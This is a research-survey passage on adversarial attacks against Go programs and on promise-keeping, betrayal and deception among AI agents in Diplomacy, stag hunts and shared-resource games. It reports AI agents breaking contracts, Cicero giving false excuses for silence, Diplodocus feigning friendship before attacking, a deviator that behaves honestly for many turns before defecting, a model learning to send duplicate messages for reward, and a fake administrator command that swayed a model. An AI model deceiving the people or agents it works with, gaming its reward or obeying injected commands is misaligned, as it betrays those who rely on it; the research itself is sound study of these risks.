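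The critics were right that a human referee would have given these games to KataGo. But KataGo's training helps to show whether it was playing for a different set of rules. Its training games used many sets of rules, and according to Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the network receives the rules in force as part of its input. The rules used in the attack were at least as common in training as any other combination. Wu estimated that they made up a few percent of the training data, or 10 to 20% including variants whose differences do not matter here.

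Some critics pointed out that KataGo had trained on modified Tromp-Taylor rules, which do not require a player to capture enemy stones inside "pass-alive" territory. In KataGo's published rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves. The KataGo stones around the territory in the disputed games were not yet pass-alive, so KataGo lost under both the original and the modified rules. The researchers had used the modified rules for scoring. At least one critic withdrew the objection after working through the definition.

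An option called friendly passing, which makes KataGo more pleasant to play against, was also suspected but does not explain the losses. According to KataGo's release notes, it makes the program more willing to answer a pass with a pass, without first clearing away dead stones. It applies to named rule sets other than Tromp-Taylor and is off by default when a user sets the rules one by one. The researchers had it switched off. It also takes effect after the opponent has passed, and in these games KataGo passed first.

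The researchers were right that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to follow, but its network had not necessarily learned everything those rules imply. The most convincing explanation is that it had not learned which positions are unsafe to pass in. A little search corrects the mistake because the program then checks the result if both sides pass, which is a loss. If KataGo had been playing to win under human rules, more search would not have changed its decision to pass.

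Several features of training could have left this gap. When KataGo trained under Japanese-style scoring, two passes started a clean-up phase instead of ending the game. Players could capture dead stones in this phase without losing points, so passing early was safe. It was also safe under Tromp-Taylor scoring if the surrounding stones were pass-alive. To shorten games, Wu had also added a tiny bias towards passing whenever passing and playing on would lead to the same score. In training, then, passing would often have turned out well while enemy stones were still on the board. The researchers suspect that games against the adversary were very different from self-play. The Overcooked agents that froze when a human left plates on the counters had a similar problem.

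KataGo learned from games against itself, none of which ended with the players agreeing on anything. It picked up a habit of passing that usually worked and happened to resemble the human convention of trusting an opponent to concede dead stones.

### What happens when KataGo may not pass

To confirm that passing caused the losses, the researchers changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

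But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both sides should leave them alone. In one position the researchers describe, the normal KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to move, so it loses its stones in the corner and ends up 25.5 points behind. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the patched KataGo and lost to the original.

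### The cyclic attack

Further training against the patched KataGo produced a much stronger attack that does not depend on passing. In the cyclic attack, the adversary first places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and KataGo's stones gradually join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture, when it is far too late to save the stones.

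In the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones are captured during play, so it loses under any scoring system, whereas people could argue that it had really won the games in the pass attack. Even a beginner could often see the danger, but Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal games.

Search helps much less against this attack. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

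People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on an online server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would be almost certain to beat anyone. The attack also works on other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which even the best human players almost never beat.

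### Attempts to defend KataGo

The researchers could patch the pass attack by hand, but according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attack was harder to stop. In December 2022, Wu introduced a mild form of adversarial training, or practice against attacks, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Within months the original adversary hardly ever won, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

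In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's method, which by then used more positions and had run for longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. The table lists how often newly trained adversaries won.

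| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate new adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

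The "gift" attack, which was new, uses the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and the rule then stops KataGo from capturing one stone in return. This revives a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Giving up the two stones would have made no sense even without the rule.

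The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. The separate adversary in the nine-round experiment won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little computing power. After each round, KataGo soon beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But it lost to variations that a human player would find hardly different. The separate adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.

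Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program playing itself faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so it has little reason to explore strange ones. If both copies misjudge rings, neither will try to build one as a trap. The researchers recommend finding a much wider range of attacks to train on, or using methods that train against many different strategies. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an attacker looks for weaknesses.

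### What Go can show about trust

Go is a zero-sum game, meaning one of pure conflict, so a player's security value is also the most it can expect against a perfect opponent. A perfect Go player could therefore assume the worst about every opponent and never turn a won position into a loss. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because resisting attacks need not make a program weaker in ordinary games. Caution hurt the buyer who demanded a specification from every supplier, but KataGo could have captured the scattered stones without giving anything up.

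The Go experiments are good evidence that self-play can leave exploitable habits in a very strong agent, and that training against one attack may not protect it from the next. They cannot measure how much an agent loses by distrusting a good partner, because the players in Go are opponents. The adversary also broke no promise, and KataGo could not retaliate by withholding future cooperation.

The one cooperative part of Go is the agreement about dead stones, which saves both players time. The patched KataGo could not make this agreement, so it played on long after the result was clear, which the researchers admit is frustrating for human opponents. These opponents had no intention of disputing the dead stones, but the program played them as it would play an exploiter. This wasted their time, which the score does not reflect.

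## Broken agreements between agents in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players can make little progress without making promises to each other, but the rules do not oblige anyone to keep them. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 special provinces called supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate, then write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them all at once.

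All units are equally strong, so a player who acts alone makes little progress. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) give the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris and block each other. If a second red unit, in Picardy, supports the first, red outnumbers blue two to one and takes Paris. Players may also support each other's units, so they bargain over support and over leaving each other alone. These talks are private, as Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Everyone sees the orders, but outsiders may not know that an order broke a promise.

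Keeping one's word in Diplomacy is therefore a convention in the wider sense, as is looking after a borrowed house. Players benefit when their partners keep promises, but they sometimes gain more by breaking their own.

### Contracts as limits on moves

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) measures how much an agent loses by assuming that its partners will keep their agreements. The researchers started with agents that played a version of Diplomacy without communication. These agents had learned first by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning. Each had a policy network, which gave a probability for every possible set of orders, and a value network, which estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers stopped training both networks and added a way to negotiate.

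In their system, a contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair of sets, (Rᵢ, Rⱼ). Rᵢ contains the actions that player *i* may still take in the coming turn, and Rⱼ does the same for player *j*. For example, a contract might forbid Red to move from Ruhr to Burgundy, require Red to move from Piedmont to Marseilles, and require Green to move from Brest to Gascony. An agent that honours a contract gives every forbidden action a probability of zero and scales up the others:

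πᵢ(a | contract) = πᵢ(a) / (total probability of all actions in Rᵢ)

If an agent would have chosen among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the contract forbids the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

The agents negotiated under one of two protocols. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players could agree only to a one-turn peace, in which neither would attack the other's units, enter or occupy the other's supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The peace took effect if both proposed it. An agent simulated the next turn several times with the peace and several times without it, and proposed peace if that gave it a better chance of winning.

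The Propose-Choose protocol allowed much more detailed deals. Each agent could offer every other player one contract that fixed all the orders of both sides for the next turn. It then chose one contract from those it had offered or received, and a deal took effect only if both parties chose the same one. An offer that mainly helped the proposer was unlikely to succeed, because the other player might have better offers. The agents therefore looked for contracts with a high Nash bargaining score, which multiplies what the two sides would gain compared with having no deal:

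score = (dᵢ − dᵢ⁰) × (dⱼ − dⱼ⁰)

Here dᵢ is player *i*'s chance of winning under the contract and dᵢ⁰ is its chance without one. Suppose both players have a 10% chance without a deal. A contract that raises their chances to 16% and 12% scores 6 × 2 = 12, whereas one that raises both to 14% scores 4 × 4 = 16. The agents prefer the more even contract, although the total gain is the same. They also take into account that a player without this deal might make one with someone else.

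Kramár and colleagues programmed agents called Baseline Negotiators to always keep their agreements and to assume that their partners would too. In games against agents that used the same networks but did not negotiate, Baseline Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often under the Propose-Choose protocol and up to 1.56 times as often under the Mutual Proposal protocol. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, since each had more partners to make agreements with.

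### What an agent gains by breaking contracts

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy allow. A Simple Deviator negotiates like a Baseline Negotiator but chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. It doesn't plan a betrayal or expect its partner to keep the deal. It still won clearly more often than Baseline Negotiators, because only they restricted their moves to honor the contracts.

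A Conditional Deviator takes advantage of its partner's reliability. It assumes that the partner will honour the contract, simulates the next turn on that basis, and compares the best action it has sampled from its unrestricted policy with the best it can find within the contract. It breaks the contract if the unrestricted action has the higher estimated value, and otherwise keeps it. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

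A Conditional Deviator is close to a pure example of a counterpart that follows only the formal rules. It looks only one turn ahead, which would be shortsighted against a player that held past deviations against it. But Baseline Negotiators ignore past deviations and agree to a new contract with the same deviator on the next turn.

### Shunning and punishment

To protect the negotiators, Kramár and colleagues wrote two kinds of defensive agent. Both behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them. A Binary Negotiator then makes no more deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to reduce the deviator's chance of winning. It still keeps its own contracts, but it now chooses actions that maximise

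Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α sets how much it cares about the punishment. The researchers used α = 1. With α = 0, the agent would be a Baseline Negotiator again, and with a very large α it would care only about making the deviator lose.

Suppose that one action would give the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another would give them 17% and 15%. At α = 1 the actions score −5 (20 − 25) and 2 (17 − 15), so the agent chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by three percentage points and the deviator's by ten. It would choose the first if α were below 0.3. The agent never makes this sacrifice against a counterpart that keeps its contracts.

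How well these defences worked depended on how many players used them. Kramár and colleagues tested every mix from one Conditional Deviator and six defenders to six deviators and one defender. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some mixes won more often than the deviators, but deviators could still have the advantage when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. A lone deviator that breaks its agreements with everyone can end up with six opponents working against it, while a lone Sanctioning Agent among six deviators has no help and may have to divide its efforts among several targets.

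Neither defence reduced what the agents gained from honest partners. Unlike the buyer who always guards, these agents take no precautions until a partner breaks a contract, so the first betrayal always succeeds. They raise no false alarms, because a contract lists exactly which actions it allows and everyone can see the orders. An agent only has to check whether its partner's action was on the list, without judging intentions or recognising a deceptive proposal in advance.

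### A deviator that waits

The Conditional Deviators did badly against Sanctioning Agents partly because they betrayed partners for tiny gains early in the game. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which honours every contract until the first turn in which the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. It then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

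The gain is the estimated value of the best unrestricted action minus that of the best action the contract allows. The measure of retaliation is the smaller of two numbers: the chance that the deviator's strongest contract partner wins, and the chance that anyone other than those two wins. Betrayal is fairly safe if the first number is low, because even the strongest partner is too weak to do much. It is also fairly safe if the second is low, because the game has become a contest between two players and the partner already has every reason to hold the deviator back.

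The researchers chose the thresholds by testing a grid of combinations, each in more than 40,000 games with one deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The best combinations gave these results.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Contracts kept** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Average turn of the breach** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of games with a breach** | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| **Games won after a breach** | 53.1% | 52.6% |
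| **Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent** | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

An average player in a seven-player game wins about one game in seven, so winning 1.7% more often adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Conditional Deviators, by contrast, had doubled or tripled their wins against agents that never retaliated. The Learned Deviator breaks agreements when its opponents are weak and it may be about to win anyway, so its high success rate after a breach may overstate how much the betrayal itself helps.

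Human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises for years of game time before one decisive betrayal. Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, but retaliation matters less as a game nears its end, as in the last rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A supplier making its final delivery can also break an agreement with less risk of retaliation.

A record of keeping 99.8% of contracts is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when a breach would decide the game. The agent's policy was the same throughout, and for about eighty turns it behaved exactly like a Baseline Negotiator. The Learned Deviator also had only two adjustable numbers, so a more flexible design might find better opportunities to deviate.

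### Why punishment is hard to sustain

A population is in equilibrium if no member can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to equilibrium but not in it. One reason is that the Learned Deviator has a small advantage, so Sanctioning Agents that kept learning might start breaking contracts themselves.

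Punishment can also set back the agent that carries it out. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish a permanent defector without giving anything up, by defecting too. In Diplomacy, a unit sent to hurt the deviator could often have captured something useful elsewhere. A Sanctioning Agent that stops retaliating after a betrayal can improve its own chances, while other players still benefit from any punishment that the rest carry out. If enough agents learn to do this, breaking contracts becomes advantageous again. Punishers also give up more as the number of deviators grows, which is when the population most needs punishment.

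The networks stayed frozen, so the experiments did not follow this process through further training. The agents also did not learn to retaliate, unlike some agents in simpler games. The researchers suggest having agents play several games against the same opponents, so that a betrayal would have consequences beyond a single game. They also suggest reputation systems, which would inform players who had not been betrayed themselves, and something like courts.

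### Cicero and the meaning of a message

Contracts that list the permitted moves exactly leave no room for misunderstanding, but people negotiate in ordinary language when they play Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Meta's agent Cicero, which also negotiated in ordinary language, using a language model combined with a planning program. According to Meta (2022), Cicero scored more than twice the human average on the website webDiplomacy.net and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

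The language model in Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, learned from more than 40,000 human games. According to Meta, an agent that only imitated those games would be easy to exploit. A player could write, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the training games, people wrote such messages only when they had reached an agreement, so an imitating agent might move its unit out of Paris even if it had agreed to nothing and the move was a serious mistake. The Hanabi agents misread signals from unfamiliar partners in a similar way, but in Diplomacy the other player gains from the mistake.

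Cicero used planning to avoid this. It predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations, then repeatedly adjusted these predictions towards actions that would benefit each player more, while keeping them close to what people would normally do. This would lower the probability of a move out of Paris that had no benefit, whatever the message said. A little search had protected KataGo from the pass attack in a similar way. Staying close to human behaviour also mattered, because a plan that only a copy of Cicero would follow is of little use with people.

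Once Cicero had a plan, its language model wrote several messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed those that were nonsensical, inconsistent or strategically harmful. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, reports in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. When it intended to attack an ally, he says, every honest message would have given the attack away, so the filters rejected them all and Cicero said nothing.

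After leaving a player's message unanswered, Cicero often apologised for not having seen it in time if it was still trying to work with that player, and claimed that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra suspects that it learned this from people who made similar excuses after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. It relied on the ordinary assumption that a silent partner is busy, and it was false even though Cicero's messages about its plans were honest. Rules against announcing false plans do not cover the silence or the excuse.

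Agents can mislead without language. Diplodocus, another Meta agent, played the version of Diplomacy without messages. In one game that Zijlstra recalls, it entered one of his home supply centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which served no tactical purpose but is a way players of this version signal friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. These are one expert's recollections, so they show that the tactics occurred but not how often.

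### How honest Cicero was with people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counted broken promises in 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums. The players knew that a computer was taking part. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked any message they received that they thought was a lie. Cicero won 20 of the games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance.

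A program translated messages into the moves they promised and compared those moves with the final orders. It found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, because only about half of the messages it flagged contained a broken commitment, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. It also could not count the times Cicero kept silent before an attack.

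People nevertheless believed that Cicero lied more than humans did, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Many of these were probably false alarms, although a message can be a lie without breaking a commitment. People were also poor at spotting real lies, and correctly identified only five of those they told each other.

They also lied more to Cicero than to other people. By their own account, 5.3% of their messages to Cicero were lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to the players' belief that Cicero does not hold grudges. If that is right, people treated Cicero much as Conditional Deviators treated Baseline Negotiators, and for the same reason.

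The study also found that communication contributed little to Cicero's success. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three players could communicate and four could not. The best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, whereas playing France instead of an average power gained 2.8. Contracts had helped Baseline Negotiators far more, but these agents knew exactly what they had agreed to and could rely on their partners to keep the agreement.

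### Language models that make promises

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy, but more recent general-purpose language models can play a full game from only a written description of the board and the legal moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 kept their promises when each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the clearest promise in the model's messages, and another compared it with the orders that followed. The table gives the share of promises that each model broke. A neutrality promise is one not to interfere, a defence promise is one not to attack, and an offence promise is one to join an attack.

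| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Offence | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. Little of this gap is due to Kimi K2 making far more promises to attack, which all the models often broke. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48%. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's, which measure broken commitments per message, including messages that promised nothing.

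Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise limited them strategically and broke the most limiting ones. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation: some of these betrayals were probably mistakes, and an ally who retaliated against them would have been punishing incompetence. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must write a correct order for the right unit. Among the models tested in the main benchmark, 6 to 14% of orders were invalid, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judges also agreed with each other only moderately.

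The experiments offer only indirect evidence of how language models respond to betrayal. In one test, Mistral Small played every power except Turkey. These powers all regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Apologies and lies changed Mistral Small's attitude noticeably more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. A Binary Negotiator would have ignored all of these messages. The test measured only how Mistral Small rated the relationship, not whether it then left itself open to attack.

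Another comparison suggests that good relations can hold a player back. OpenAI's o3 stayed on friendly terms with other powers even when it had a large army, while Kimi K2 did not. The two models scored about the same with negotiation, but o3 did clearly better without it, by 3.1 points on a scale that rewards survival, supply centres and early victory. This fits Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, but it could also mean that Kimi K2 gained more from negotiating.

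Further training could make such a model more willing to break promises. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen3 model on Diplomacy, giving it one point for each supply centre it gained and deducting one for each it lost. The model also received a small reward for each message, and it learned to send duplicates. No part of the reward depended on keeping promises, and games lasted only ten phases, so betrayed allies had little time to retaliate.

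Yan and colleagues searched thousands of game records for behaviour that changed during training. One candidate was an agent proposing pacts with powers it secretly planned to attack. But telling a language model to look for this did not make it significantly better at telling whether a game came from early or late in training. The clearer changes were in style and information-gathering, such as speaking like Napoleon and asking other players more questions. In a separate test, the researchers instructed an untrained model to use ten of the behaviours they had found, including building coalitions and returning favours. Its average score over ten games was 43.65, compared with 38.20 without the instructions, but the test did not separate the effect of returning favours from that of the other nine behaviours.

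## Language-model agents facing liars, defectors and hard bargainers

The Diplomacy experiments measured how often language models break their own promises. The way these models are trained gives some reason to expect that they will be too trusting when someone else breaks a promise. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, and its developer then trains it further by rewarding answers that people find helpful. Neither stage mainly involves counterparts who profit from the model's mistakes.

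### Where a model's trust might come from

In most writing, the phrase "as we agreed" follows an agreement, and a document headed "minutes of the board" comes from a board. A model that has learned these patterns will tend to take such text at face value. Cicero's developers expected agents that only imitated human Diplomacy games to have the same weakness.

Training for helpfulness rewards a model for doing what the user asks, and the user is normally the person the model is supposed to serve. A customer who asks a model-run shop for a discount is making the same kind of request, but the model is supposed to serve the shop.

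A third possible source appears in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when the other agent is a peer with its own goals. An agent that treats another as a tool has no reason to consider the other's goals.

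These explanations are plausible but mostly untested. Anthropic suspected that helpfulness training was why a shop run by Claude kept giving things away, but did not compare Claude with a model that lacked such training. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found large differences in how models respond to a liar, but could not tell whether these came from training on human feedback, the models' size or the way they follow instructions.

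A model that trusts a liar may still know about lying, since models have also learned from the many swindles in human writing. In the experiments for *Fig*, five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted a betrayal in 49.7% of the episodes designed to tempt them into one. The researchers had told them to play to win, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

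### A liar in a stag hunt

El Mir and colleagues tested groups of four models, mostly from 2024, in a version of the stag hunt. In each round, every player broadcast one word, and then all four chose simultaneously what to hunt. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, those who hunted hares got 3 and those who hunted the stag got 0. Each game lasted five rounds, and players could see all earlier words, choices and payoffs.

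In the main test, one randomly chosen player always broadcast "stag" but hunted hares. The rules allowed it to break its word, since the messages were not binding. The table shows how often the honest players chose stag in each round, averaged over 20 games.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liar** | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| **One player lies half the time** | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
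| **One player always lies** | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| **Two players always lie** | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

El Mir and colleagues report that the honest players noticed the betrayal within one round and that 50% of them kept cooperating with a constant liar. But the 50% is an average over all five rounds, including the first, before anyone had seen a lie. From the second round on, the average was about 38%.

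Hunting the stag makes sense only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will join in. Trying again after the first betrayal may be reasonable, but a fifth attempt is not. An agent that trusts once and then switches to hares gets 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other four, an average of 2.4 a round. Models that usually gave up on the stag after a betrayal earned almost the same, 2.42. Models that usually kept trying earned 0.45, although they could have guaranteed themselves 3 by always hunting hares.

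Trusting at first was reasonable. In games without a liar, players averaged 8 points a round. If *p* is the probability that the group is honest, an agent that trusts until someone betrays it earns about 8*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*), while one that always hunts hares earns 3. Trusting first is better whenever *p* is above roughly 11%. The threshold was 83% for the buyer who had to decide whether to pay a supplier in advance. It is much lower here partly because a liar can fool this agent only once.

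### Which models gave up

El Mir and colleagues counted how often each model permanently stopped choosing stag after the first betrayal. Mixtral did so in all 13 of its games as an honest player and DeepSeek-V3 in all 19, but Llama 3.3 did so in only 3 of 13 and Qwen2.5 in 2 of 15. Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned betrayal in 88 to 92% of their written reasoning, compared with 16 to 21% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, which wrote mostly about the need to coordinate. These last two models may therefore have overlooked the lie rather than forgiven it.

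Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the experiments, gave up for good in all 17 of its four-player games, which was no better than the much older Mixtral. In six-player games, it gave up in only 8 of 14. GPT-4o was even less consistent, giving up in all 27 of its four-player games but only 10 of 27 games with five or six players. In some of the four-player games, GPT-4o hunted hares from the start, before anyone had lied, which reflects general caution rather than a response to betrayal.

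The liar gained nothing from the deception, because it got 3 points for hunting hares no matter what the others believed. In the first round, when almost everyone else hunted the stag, it would usually have earned 10 by joining them. It gave up those points and left the others with 0. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models deal with a saboteur than of how they deal with a counterpart that follows only the formal rules.

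The player who lied half the time averaged 2.64 points a round, 11% more than the 2.37 averaged by the players it deceived, but the margins of error (0.80 and 0.73) are far larger than the difference. It would have earned 3 points a round by hunting hares every time instead of trying to cooperate.

### Suspicion when nobody is lying

El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a liar in which players could see only some of the messages. In a ring, each player saw its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central player saw every message and the others saw only the central player's. The instructions explained these limits in some games but not in others. The table gives the share of choices for the stag, then the average payoff.

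| | Instructions explain who sees what | Instructions do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone sees everything** | 82%, 7.6 | 100%, 10 |
| **Ring** | 35%, 2.4 | 100%, 10 |
| **Star** | 24%, 2.3 | 88%, 8.4 |

Players in the ring lacked the same message in both versions, so the missing information cannot explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that explaining the ring led the models to think about unseen players with unknown intentions. If so, the models' wariness was unfounded. Knowing about the ring cut the average payoff from 7.6 to 2.4, almost as large a drop as a constant liar caused, from 8 to 1.5.

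The comparison is flawed because the instructions that did not mention the limits also left out the number of players. Cooperation differed between the two versions even when everyone saw everything, so the wording must account for part of the effect. Still, a few sentences in the instructions moved the same models from trusting everyone to trusting almost nobody, so their trust can't be simply a fixed result of training.

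### One defector in a shared fishery

In the stag hunt, a single defector makes success impossible by definition, but a shared resource can survive a little overuse, which gives the other agents some time to react. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation in which four agents share a resource, such as a stock of fish. In each round the agents negotiate in ordinary language and then decide how much to take. The simulation ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if the resource runs out.

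The researchers made one agent uncooperative and gave it a plan for the whole game. A language model first wrote several plans. The program rejected those that broke the simulation's rules or did not match the intended behaviour, so a defector could break promises and customs but was not supposed to break a formal rule. The program scored the remaining plans on how well they fitted the behaviour, how much the defector would gain, how hard they would be to detect, and how persuasive their messages were. It then revised the best plan after every round in response to what the other agents did.

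| Behaviour | What the defector does | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Greed | Takes more than its share while sounding cooperative | A custom, or a promise if the agents agreed on limits |
| Deception | Promises restraint and plans to defect | A promise |
| Threats | Pressures others into giving up their share | A custom |
| First move | Takes so much early that others have little choice | A custom |
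| Panic buying | Takes too much for fear that others will | A custom |
| Punishment | Harms agents that overuse the resource | Nothing, if others broke the limits first |

The average number of rounds that the resource lasted depended on the model playing the four agents.

| Model | All four cooperate | One defector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 |
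| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their results as perfect stability among cooperative agents and collapse within one to seven rounds when one agent defects. However, only the two GPT models had perfect stability, and Mistral 7B agents ruined the fishery in the first round even without a defector. With a defector, the newest model, GPT-5-mini, sustained the resource longest, and in 20% of those runs it lasted all 12 rounds.

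Careful planning made the defector more destructive. The system's health score combined survival, catch, equality and restraint. A defector that made a single unchecked plan cut this score to about half the cooperative level, and one that chose the best of several plans cut it to 27%.

The defectors probably took less than they would have by cooperating. When all four copies of GPT-5-mini cooperated, each took 120 units over the game. With a defector, the average fell to 55.1 each, or about 220 in total. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.2. In a group of four, no agent's share can exceed the Gini coefficient plus 1/4, so the defector can have taken at most about 45% of the total, or 99 units. This is a rough estimate from averages, but the same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini gives about 105, also below 120. A more patient exploiter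 would have kept to the limits until near the end, like the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy.

Agents that were greedy or moved first ruined the fishery fastest, while deceptive agents took longer. Punishing agents did the least damage because they acted only after another agent had taken too much, so they are more like the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy than like defectors.

The collapse is weak evidence that the other agents were too trusting. Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured how much the agents took and how long the resource lasted, but not what the agents believed. A fishery can run out because three agents keep believing the fourth, or because they stop believing it and rush to take what is left.

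### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can also lose in a negotiation where nobody lies or breaks a custom. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery time, warranty and colour. Each side had its own private weights, θ, for these terms. A contract *x* was worth

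U(x) = θ · φ(x)

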